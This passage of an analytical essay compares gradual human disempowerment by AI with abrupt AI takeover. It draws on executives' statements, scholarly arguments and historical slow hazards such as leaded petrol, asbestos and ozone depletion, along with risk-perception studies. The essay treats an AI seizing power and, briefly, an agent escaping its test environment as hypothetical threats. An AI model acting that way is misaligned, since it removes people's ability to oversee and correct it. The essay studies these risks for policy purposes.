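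Rival executives objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes letting AI govern society, but often favours letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He would consider slowing or stopping some uses to limit job losses, or to keep AI from developing its successors without enough human supervision. He also accused rivals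 of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

In public, these executives all oppose letting AI govern, and their companies all sell systems that complete longer and longer tasks. The line Amodei draws does not address Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because in their account nobody votes to be governed by AI. A bank automates its lending, a ministry automates the drafting of its rules, and a newspaper automates its editing. Each of these is a task, but together such tasks make up a large part of running a country.

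A more useful test is whether people could take a decision back. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and a regulator can withdraw the car's licence. Withdrawing it would be much harder if nobody had learned to drive for 40 years. Understanding matters too. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that in 5, 10 or 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A parliament that did not understand the financial system would still have the legal right to change it but would not know what to change.

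Some people in the industry accept a handover without thinking it desirable. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". In a lecture at Harvard, which The Harvard Crimson covered in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said it rests on a shared sense that the outcome is inevitable. He urged his audience to reject it, and published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who did not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity but saw no other option, and feared that everyone might die instead. These accounts come from a lecture and a few conversations, so they don't show how common the belief is. But if it is common among the people building AI, it could help bring about the handover, since people rarely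 work to prevent what they consider inevitable.

### Could institutions adapt as AI spreads?

Davidson thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. He agrees that people must prepare in advance for an AI takeover or a coup, but he argues that a gradual loss of influence would be visible as it happened. Once it had begun, researchers would understand it far better and could use more capable AI to help fix it. If everyone were about to lose everything, they would all have a strong reason to act.

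In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change their habits, rules and staff. On this view, institutions can adjust to AI as they did to earlier technologies, and people can stay in control while AI does more of the work.

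Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that progress will stop after the world they describe. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have predicted computers. Because they reject the idea of a fast takeoff, they see no need to plan further ahead.

Progress in 2026 has made part of this argument outdated. METR's estimate of how much AI research has accelerated at Anthropic makes a fast takeoff much harder to dismiss. Adoption can also be quick. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). If AI research keeps accelerating, institutions may still be adjusting to the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe when people have to deal with the one after it.

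The claim about slow adoption has held up better outside software than within it. An AI company can use a new model as soon as it is ready, and programmers can test code before they rely on it. Hospitals and courts have fewer ways to check the output and more rules to follow. American working hours have also risen slightly, so they show no sign that AI is already replacing people across the economy.

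But slow adoption does not rule out gradual disempowerment. It could give institutions decades to adjust, but they might spend those decades becoming more dependent on AI. Each step would look like normal technology to the people taking it. The outcome depends on whether institutions adapt in ways that keep people influential. A hospital that has adapted well by its own standards may simply need fewer staff.

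### Would people resist?

Jedlička thinks that Kulveit and colleagues underestimate the public. The feedback loops in their account and in Kasirzadeh's all make matters worse, and he sees none in which growing harm provokes people to stop it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people decide whether to go through. Jedlička finds many examples in history of people who refused, including the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines during the Swing Riots of the early 1830s.

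He sees early signs of similar resistance to AI. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on its use, activists have held hunger strikes, and some opponents have tried to spoil training data. Workers whose jobs are at risk today are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than weavers could. Another reason to expect resistance is psychological, since people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to win it back.

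Jedlička also expects countries to respond to AI differently. The European Union regulates markets more heavily and protects workers better than the US does, and China's ruling party can restrict AI when it chooses. The permanent, worldwide loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to overcome these differences. People within a country would also divide. Those whose income depended on AI might defend it politically, while those who had lost work or independence might form a movement against it.

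Opposition to AI has grown. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. Mills reports that some AI leaders fear talk of handing over decisions will make the backlash worse. But someone who objects to a noisy data centre and a higher electricity bill may still be happy to let an AI system handle their taxes. The survey shows that people will resist visible local harms, and provides little evidence about whether they would resist a gradual loss of influence that came with better services.

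The historical examples also fit the gradual argument better than Jedlička suggests. He acknowledges that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and power looms spread anyway. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. The same resistance could therefore succeed while people are still needed but fail 20 years later.

A similar difficulty arises when countries adopt different policies. A country that limited AI to protect human influence might remain an example for others to follow. But if it fell behind its rivals, its voters or generals could demand that it catch up. How well its policy survived would depend on how much the country lost by being cautious, which Greenblatt and Krueger disagree about.

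Jedlička's case makes a smooth and peaceful decline less likely, but it does not show that the people who resisted would win. He warns against survivorship bias, since people can look back on earlier technological traps only because their societies escaped them. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. He also thinks events might follow the gradual story for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it.

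### How much time would a warning leave?

Both Davidson and Jedlička assume that people would notice the harm while they could still do something about it. A simple calculation shows how much this depends on speed. Suppose that the harm doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the point of no return. Then

warning time = doubling time × log₂(harm at the point of no return / harm when recognised)

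If people recognise the harm when it is a tenth of the way to the point of no return, it will reach that point after about 3.3 more doublings. That takes about 27 years if the harm doubles every 8 years, and about 5 years if it doubles every 18 months.

| Harm when recognised, as a share of its level at the point of no return | Warning time if it doubles every 8 years | Warning time if it doubles every 18 months |
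|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53 years | 10 years |
| 10% | 27 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 8 years | 1.5 years |

By the same calculation, if an effective remedy takes ten years to agree on and put in place, people facing the slower harm can wait until it is 42% of the way to the point of no return. People facing the faster harm have to act at about 1%, when the evidence would probably still be weak and most experts might reasonably disagree.

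A real loss of influence might not grow this regularly. It could slow down once AI had taken over the easy tasks, and early reforms could lengthen the doubling time even if they did not solve the problem. Davidson may also be right that AI will help people design remedies faster. But elections, court cases and negotiations move at human speed unless people hand them over to AI too, which would itself reduce human influence.

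The response could also slow as people lost bargaining power. A union that could win a concession within months while it represented half the workforce might need years once its share shrank. Adding that effect to the table would shorten the time people could safely wait, but nobody has estimated by how much.

Late recognition is a particular danger here because the usual signs might mislead people, as rising wages would in the model by Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson's advice to wait makes most sense for remedies whose details depend on how AI develops, such as the design of a basic income, and least sense for measurement. If a government waited until the harm was obvious to start recording which decisions AI systems make, it would have no earlier figures for comparison and could not tell whether it had 27 years left or 5.

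## How governments have dealt with slow hazards

A lack of measurements of lead in people before industrial pollution helped to delay action on leaded petrol for decades. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory the car and petrol industries funded, compared factory workers who handled the lead additive with men who did other jobs in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural in the human body and harmless at such levels. When critics objected that everyone in the plant had absorbed lead, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too, but pollution had also reached the farmers. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the mistake stood until 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson used evidence such as ice cores to show that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their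 pre-industrial ancestors.

Leaded petrol is a slow-onset hazard, meaning that it builds over years with no single event to mark its start. The table compares how governments responded to it and to four other slow-onset hazards. Here, a remedy is effective if it ends nearly all new use of the harmful product or, for climate change and antibiotic resistance, if it brings a lasting fall in the harm.

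| Hazard | First credible warning | First binding limits | Effective remedy | Years from warning to limits | Years from warning to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 1978 (US), 1987 (treaty) | 1996 (US and EU), 2010 (worldwide) | 4 or 13 | 22 or 36 |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1973 (US) | 1996 (US), 2021 (worldwide) | 51 | 74 or 99 |
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931 (UK) | 1999 (UK) | 33 | 101 |
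| Climate change | 1979 | 1997 (treaty) | None so far | 18 | 47 and counting |
| Antibiotic resistance | 1945 | 1971 (UK, animal feed) | None so far | 26 | 81 and counting |

The dates for the asbestos and ozone warnings come from *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), a European Environment Agency report on hazards that governments were slow to control. Other starting dates are possible. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), mentions an 1896 paper on climate change. Counting from that paper would put the first binding limits 101 years after the warning instead of 18. The 1898 asbestos warning concerned lung damage, and the agency treats mesothelioma, the cancer most closely tied to asbestos, as unforeseen before 1959. Counting from 1959, the British ban took 40 years. But no reasonable choice of dates brings any of the five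 remedies within 20 years of the warning.

### Leaded petrol and asbestos

In October 1924, soon after leaded petrol was introduced, five workers at a New Jersey plant that made its lead additive died within days of one another, some after violent hallucinations, and 35 others had severe symptoms. Newspapers covered the deaths heavily, and New York State banned the fuel. The US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, after which the manufacturer suspended sales. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned there that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

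An expert committee spent seven months studying 252 people, found no good grounds for a ban and urged the government to fund long-term research. Sales of the additive resumed, but the government never funded the research, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for all of it. The workers' deaths had drawn attention to acute poisoning in factories, but the larger danger was small doses on every street, which a short study could not assess.

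The delay in cutting lead from petrol ended partly for a reason unrelated to health, which was that lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters. General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit these converters to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules in 1973 to cut lead in petrol, and the courts upheld them after a long legal fight. Government-funded research had also begun to challenge the industry's claims. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in petrol halved and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Much of the health benefit therefore came well before the final American ban on leaded fuel for cars in 1996.

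Britain first regulated asbestos in 1931, 33 years after the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers. Her superiors circulated her report but did not act on it. The regulations followed a 1930 government study, which found that 66% of people who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rules covered only part of the manufacturing process, left out the builders and insulation workers who used the material, and led to only two prosecutions by 1968, as Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos*.

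Asbestos diseases take roughly 10 to 40 years to appear, which let defenders of the industry repeat the same argument for most of a century. Each time evidence of harm emerged, factories had become less dusty, so a company could say that the harm came from past conditions. It would take another 20 years to prove that the new conditions were harmful too, and by then they had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". AI developers could make a similar argument much more often. A study of how people lose skills or judgement might take five years, and the developer could truthfully reply that it had withdrawn the model four years earlier.

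Healthy survivors also misled people. Workers at British asbestos plants in the 1980s pointed to pensioners who came to the annual party after decades in the factory, but this left out those who had died young.

By the 1970s substitutes existed for most uses of asbestos, although cartels had slowed their spread. Journalists, unions and local politicians kept up the pressure. In 1982 the television documentary *Alice, a Fight for Life* followed Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who was dying of mesothelioma after a few months' work at an asbestos plant. Some scientists called the film emotional, but it soon led the government to adopt recommendations that had been waiting since 1979 and then to tighten exposure limits. The hazard had not grown worse in 1982, but the programme drew attention to one person's illness rather than a death rate.

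By a Dutch estimate, the Netherlands would have avoided about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 asbestos victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965, once most experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, rather than in 1993. Most of the harm thus came from delay after the evidence was good, and better early detection would not have prevented it. Harremoës and colleagues similarly thought a lack of political will had mattered even more across their cases than a lack of trusted information.

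### Climate change and antibiotic resistance

Climate change has had plenty of research and visible disasters. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. In 1992 governments signed a framework convention without binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits for rich countries only, did not take effect until 2005, and never bound the US.

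Sunstein argues that perceived costs explain much of this. Prominent studies at the time suggested that Kyoto would cost Americans far more than it gained them, partly because the whole economy depended on fossil fuels and developing countries had no limits to meet. Daniel Magraw objected that Sunstein played down other differences between climate change and ozone depletion, and that cost-benefit analysis was unreliable. But the perceived cost mattered politically even if the studies were wrong, and it has since changed. Solar power became much cheaper after 2010. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* put warming this century at about 2.8°C under current policies, down from 3 to 3.5°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. Emissions still rose by 2.3% in 2024.

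Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his Nobel lecture in December 1945 that people might take too little of the drug and so breed microbes it could not kill. Britain stopped farmers from using penicillin and tetracyclines to fatten animals in 1971, Sweden banned all antibiotics for that purpose in 1986, and the EU did the same in 2006. These bans addressed only one cause of resistance. In 2023, about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide resisted antibiotic treatment, according to a 2025 World Health Organization report. In 2024, UN members made a non-binding promise to cut deaths linked to resistance by 10% by 2030.

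Antibiotic resistance resembles gradual disempowerment in that no one intends the combined result of many individually sensible decisions. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic just in case may be helping the patient, and a farmer who refuses to use antibiotics may lose money to a neighbour who does. The harm comes later, to people neither of them will meet. For decades, new drugs arrived quickly enough to hide the growing resistance.

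### How much did the ozone hole matter?

Of the five slow hazards, governments dealt most successfully with ozone depletion, which was also the only one to become visible suddenly. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were safe, useful chemicals found in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift slowly into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

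Eleven years later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen by about 40%. People soon called this the ozone hole, and satellite images of it reached newspapers, Senate hearings and diplomats. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Sunstein thinks the vividness of the discovery played a significant part in bringing about the treaty.

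Much of the response, however, came before the discovery of the ozone hole. American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half within a few years of the first warning, and the US banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Sunstein points out that people could easily picture skin cancer and lost almost nothing by giving up spray cans. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that countries adopted the Vienna Convention, which set up the later negotiations, two months before the paper on the hole appeared.

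Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that during the talks most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly that did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. The Open University reports that some participants thought the hole played little part in the negotiations. Negotiators could have been influenced by the hole without citing it, so their memories don't settle the matter. But they signed the treaty before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the hole.

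US officials had also tried presenting the danger as sudden. In 1985 they stressed a new theory that ozone might collapse abruptly, and argued that this possibility justified immediate action. European governments accused them of scaremongering and did not change their position. Britain wanted to protect Imperial Chemical Industries, a large CFC exporter. Warnings of a sudden catastrophe did not outweigh that interest, even though ozone over Antarctica was in fact collapsing.

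Cheap substitutes probably mattered more. The American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had spent about $70 million looking for alternatives in the late 1970s. In 1986 it revived the search and supported an international limit, which broke the industry's united opposition, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). Dialogue Earth reports that a DuPont manager later spoke of a billion-pound market for the replacements. The threat of regulation encouraged the search for substitutes, and progress on substitutes made regulation easier to accept, so neither fully explains the outcome.

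There were also few producers. Thirteen companies founded joint programmes to test the new chemicals, and the number later grew to 17. Governments could control the supply, so they did not have to persuade every refrigerator owner to change their behaviour.

The US government's own calculations made the choice look easy. Sunstein reproduces the EPA's estimates of the benefits and costs to Americans, in billions of 1985 dollars, along with the expected loss of ozone:

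| Policy | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Ozone lost by 2050 | Ozone lost by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| US acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The estimated benefits of the treaty were about 170 times its cost. The exact ratio is unreliable because it depended on a projection of more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165, but even a large error would have left the benefits greater than the cost. Andersen and Clubb, in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*, say that policymakers often respond to an early warning only once someone has estimated the cost of ignoring it. In this case, a study by the president's economic advisers helped end an argument inside the administration.

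On these figures, the US would have gained even by acting alone. But that would only have delayed the damage, since other countries' emissions would have destroyed almost as much ozone by 2100. Getting those countries to join took further concessions. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone depletion was a "rich man's problem" that needed a rich man's solution, and the eventual agreement gave poorer countries financial help and ten extra years to comply. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

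The ozone hole had a clearer effect on policy after the treaty. An expedition that was still in Antarctica during the final talks found high levels of chlorine there, and in March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs were responsible for the hole and that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe and Asia. The models behind the treaty had predicted none of this. Governments agreed in 1990 to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and the US and EU had stopped making and importing them by 1996, with minor exceptions and limited economic disruption, according to Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. The world has phased out almost 99% of ozone-depleting substances (*The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*).

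The ozone hole probably made the response faster and much stronger, but governments already had a treaty process, a willing industry and a cheap alternative. They have lacked these advantages on climate change, and none of the many alarming events it has produced has had a comparable effect.

Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, so a government worried about an abrupt takeover can concentrate on them. Their small number helps much less with gradual disempowerment, which would happen through the millions of employers, officials and households that use AI. Limiting disempowerment would require an alternative they could use, and the obvious one is human labour, which many of them would be giving up because it cost more.

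The ozone hole is also a real example of slow damage causing sudden change. Benedick explains that chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion before the effect on ozone became evident. Once chlorine passed about two parts per billion, springtime ozone collapsed. American and Japanese satellites had recorded the fall, but their software rejected the readings as errors because they were so far from model predictions. The case fits one part of Kasirzadeh's account, in which repeated small changes use up a safety margin unnoticed. The damage was not permanent, although a UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that Antarctic ozone would not return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

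### Focusing events and creeping crises

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda. In his 1997 book *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that such events lead to more policy change when organised groups are ready to use them. Congress had argued over oil pollution bills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and it passed a major law within 17 months. Hurricanes did far more damage, but no comparable movement pushed for policy change after them.

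Some problems never produce an event as clear as an oil spill. The crisis management researchers Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard call them creeping crises. Their 2020 article *Hiding in Plain Sight* defines a creeping crisis as a threat to something a society values or depends on that develops over time and across places. Smaller incidents foreshadow it, attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities deal with it only partly or inadequately. The researchers and their colleagues have studied antibiotic resistance, among other cases. Hospitals report outbreaks, ministers publish plans, and interest fades until the next outbreak.

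An ordinary crisis forces officials to decide something by a certain date. In a creeping crisis, they can nearly always wait another year with few personal consequences, and they may not be sure whose job it is to act. This problem would be unusually severe with gradual disempowerment, which would involve the economy, culture and the state at once, because no existing ministry is responsible for all three.

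The idea of a creeping crisis is better for describing neglect than for measuring how common it is. Its definition includes an inadequate response, so it excludes slow threats that governments handled well. It also excludes worries that faded because they were mistaken. To find out whether a hazard's speed affects how well governments respond, researchers need to compare fast and slow harms that they did not select for having gone badly.

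### News, votes and hunger

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg examined whether American television networks covered about 5,000 natural disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002, and whether the US government sent relief. Volcanoes and earthquakes made the news far more often than slow disasters with similar death tolls. A food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of network coverage.

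News coverage and relief could go together simply because both respond to need. To separate the effect of coverage from that of need, Eisensee and Strömberg compared disasters that happened at busy and quiet times for other news. They measured how crowded the news was by how many minutes each broadcast gave to its top three stories, and also looked at disasters during the Olympic Games, which do not affect how much help victims need. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving American relief. Between the busiest and quietest news periods, the ratio was about six to one.

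This is strong evidence that attention changes what governments do, at least when the decision is close. The evidence concerns emergency aid to foreign countries, which is cheap and gets little notice from voters. Attention may have less effect when an effective response would cost a powerful industry money, as the first 60 years of asbestos regulation suggest.

Famine and chronic hunger make a useful comparison because the same government can face both. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen observed that India had prevented major famines since independence in 1947. They gave much of the credit to elections and a free press, since a government that let people starve could expect to be criticised and voted out. Chronic hunger also killed people every year, but it did not provoke such criticism.

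Drèze and Sen compared death rates in India and China in the mid-1980s to show how large the quiet toll was. India had about 12 deaths a year per thousand people and China had 7. With India's population at 781 million,

extra deaths a year in India = 781 million × (12 − 7) / 1,000 ≈ 3.9 million

China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people. By this reckoning, India lost more people than that every eight years because its normal death rate was higher than China's. The gap includes deaths from poor health care as well as hunger, so famine relief alone could not have closed it. Employing people on public works for a season is much easier than improving clinics, schools and diets for decades. Here too, it is therefore hard to separate the effect of a hazard's speed from the effect of what it costs to address. Suddenness did not save people in China, where there was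 no opposition press to report the famine and officials hid it from their superiors.

Voters do not necessarily reward preparation, even for sudden disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with county results in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Counties that received more relief gave more votes to the president's party. Spending on preparedness brought no detectable gain in votes, although they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent around $3 billion a year on relief and around $200 million a year on preparedness.

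The study does not show exactly why voters behaved this way. They may not have known about the preparedness spending, or may have cared more about visible help. Either explanation is bad news for people who want to prepare for an abrupt AI takeover. Storm victims can reward a president who sends help afterwards, but after a successful takeover there would be no relief effort and no next election, so nearly all the useful work would be the kind of preparation that voters ignored.

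### Sudden hazards and the cycle of neglect

Sudden events can lead to quick agreements. Five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986, countries adopted a convention that required them to notify one another of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. It obliged them to do little more than share information. Even after the worst nuclear accident in history, governments argued for years over broader safety rules for nuclear power stations and did not adopt a treaty on them until 1994.

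Preparation for pandemics tends to lapse. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank set up after the West African Ebola epidemic, warned of a "cycle of panic and neglect" in its report *A World at Risk*. Governments spent heavily during an outbreak and lost interest afterwards. The US, for example, sent out about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had replaced few of them when Covid arrived.

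Covid led to very fast work on vaccines, but diplomacy was slower. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, but put off an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of research. No country could sign the agreement until the annex was settled. If the slowness of a hazard were the main obstacle to preparing for it, pandemics should have been one of the easiest cases, since they are frightening, visible and expensive, and everyone had just lived through one.

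A false alarm can also weaken the case for preparing. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after reports of a rare nerve disorder among people who had received the vaccine. Preparing may have been reasonable given what officials knew at the start, but the episode made later warnings easier to doubt.

The sudden and slow cases have a good deal in common. Governments acted when the cost seemed low, a solution was available and someone powerful stood to gain, or at least not to lose much. A dramatic event could get their attention for a while, but it did less to keep them spending money on a danger that had caused no recent incidents, and it could not create a cheap substitute where none existed.

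### How far the comparison with AI goes

Five hazards are too few for a statistical test, and they were chosen with hindsight. A list of famous late responses makes early warnings look more reliable than they are, because it leaves out warnings that proved wrong. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to correct for this in a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency. They examined 88 cases that critics had called regulatory false alarms and judged that only four really were, one of them the swine flu programme. That suggests critics exaggerate the number of false alarms, but the 88 cases came from published complaints about regulation, so they don't show what share of all early warnings turn out to be right.

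Governments in these cases also mostly acted too slowly for the record to be a direct guide for AI. Informal estimates put a gradual loss of control at five to ten years, which is less time than passed between the first warning about ozone and the treaty. The ten-year remedy in the last section's example would be fast compared with these five cases. The serious ozone negotiations in 1987 took less than a year, which shows that governments can move quickly at the end of a process. But by then scientists had spent more than a decade building the case, and industry had done some of the work on substitutes.

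Above all, none of these hazards greatly weakened the institutions that had to respond to it. Antibiotic resistance deprives doctors of drugs they need, but health ministries can still regulate prescriptions. Lead may have come closest to weakening institutions, because it damages the brain. In a study of more than 2,000 American children published in 1979, Needleman found that those with more lead in their milk teeth had IQ scores about five points lower. Judges and regulators who had grown up around leaded petrol still got rid of it. When Britain banned asbestos in 1999, its government had at least as much power over factories as it had a century earlier, when it ignored Lucy Deane. If a government waited that long to deal with gradual disempowerment, the companies it wanted to restrain might no longer need the country's workers and customers, or the government's permission.

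## How people judge sudden and slow hazards

Governments respond to what people worry about, and people's worries don't closely follow how much harm a hazard does. People may not notice a slow harm, may notice it but come to accept it as normal, or may know it is serious and still rank it below more vivid dangers. These failures need different remedies. Better measurements can help people who have not noticed a change, but will do little for people who know about it and have more urgent worries.

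### Dread and unfamiliarity

*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, gives the standard account of how people judge hazards. He and his colleagues asked people to rate 81 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on traits such as how new each one was and whether people chose to expose themselves to it. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the pattern in the ratings. Dread is high when people feel that they cannot control a hazard, do not choose to face it and could die from it in large numbers. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions, while microwave ovens and antibiotics were unfamiliar but caused little dread.

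Dread mattered more for policy. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements followed yearly deaths more closely. For example, experts regard nuclear power as relatively safe, while other people rate it as very risky. *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’* suggests that this difference probably reduces the energy supply.

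Slovic's group repeated the ratings in 1987 with similar results. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later objected that the two dimensions predict a hazard's average rating much better than they predict any one person's.

There seems to be no comparable study of the two AI scenarios, but Slovic's descriptions suggest roughly where they would fall:

| Characteristic | Abrupt takeover | Gradual loss of influence |
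|---|---|---|
| *Dread* | | |
| Could kill many people at once | Yes, in most versions | No |
| People feel unable to control it | Yes | Not at first |
| People do not choose to face it | Yes | Partly, since many choose to use AI |
| *Unfamiliarity* | | |
| New | Yes | Yes as a whole, but most steps look ordinary |
| Hard to observe | Yes, until the seizure | Yes |
| Slow to show its effects | Possibly | Yes |

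An abrupt AI takeover would score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, much like a nuclear accident. A gradual loss of human influence would also be fairly unfamiliar, but people would feel little dread until late in the process, so they would probably see less need for strict regulation.

Slovic also noticed that a small accident with a technology that people dread and do not understand can have large consequences, because they take it as a sign of worse to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station killed nobody at the time but badly damaged the American nuclear industry. Similarly, an AI agent that briefly escaped its test environment might alarm people more than news that ten thousand offices had automated their decisions.

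### Is it irrational to fear sudden deaths more?

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving was more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 people died on the roads as a result. Terrorism is a typical dread risk, a hazard that can kill many people at once and that people fear more than its expected death toll would suggest.

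Psychologists often treat this extra fear as a bias. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, argue that the fear is reasonable, because a population loses more when 100 people die at once than when ten die every year for ten years. Their evidence comes from computer simulations.

In the simplest example, 40 people are split equally into four age groups. At each step, the oldest group dies, everyone else moves up a group, and each young adult has one child. A disaster kills five young adults at once, while a disease kills one young adult at each of the first five steps.

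| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population after the disaster | 35 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Population with the disease | 39 | 37 | 35 | 33 | 31 | 30 |
| Difference | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Both populations end up at 30, but the differences along the way add up to 20. The disaster causes a greater loss because its victims die sooner and have fewer children.

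Three sets of larger simulations gave broadly the same result. One compared killing 30% of a small population at once with killing the same number over ten years. Over a century, the population lost more years of life when the deaths were sudden: 906 more if it was growing, 355 if it was stable and 137 if it was shrinking. In a simulated group of 160 people, the difference was largest when children or young adults died. It was smaller for older victims, and sometimes the slow deaths caused the greater loss.

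Some extra fear of sudden deaths is justified because they can take away more years of life. If 100 people die at the start of a decade, instead of ten at the start of each year, they lose an average of 4.5 more years each, or 450 years in total. Bodemer and colleagues did not measure people's actual fear, so their simulations cannot show whether it is proportionate.

*The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012) found that fear peaked for hazards that kill around 100 people and did not increase for larger groups. It proposes that people are particularly sensitive to losing about as many people as they see regularly. If the same is true of AI, people may not dread human extinction much more than a plane crash, and even a sudden AI catastrophe could get less attention than its stakes deserve.

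### Do people notice slow changes?

Frogs try to escape from water that is slowly heated, contrary to the popular story that they stay in it until they die. The story also says that a frog will jump out of boiling water, but the frog would probably be too badly hurt to jump. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz reported that a healthy frog tried to escape as its water warmed, while a frog whose brain he had removed did not. A few other nineteenth-century researchers said that frogs would stay if the heating was slow enough, but the zoologist Victor Hutchison has since rejected the idea.

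The best-known experiment on whether humans behave like the frog in the story has not held up either. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed 76 people pictures of a jar that held about $10 in pennies and asked them to approve or reject an estimate of the amount beside each picture. Participants earned money for approving estimates, and more for higher ones, but risked a $5 penalty if a random check found the estimate was more than 10% out. For half of them, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. For the other half, the estimates stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14.

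Both groups then judged the same inflated estimates for six rounds. Participants who had seen the gradual rise reportedly approved 52% of them, and the others approved 24%. That is a large effect, about 0.86 standard deviations. The paper reports similar results from three further experiments.

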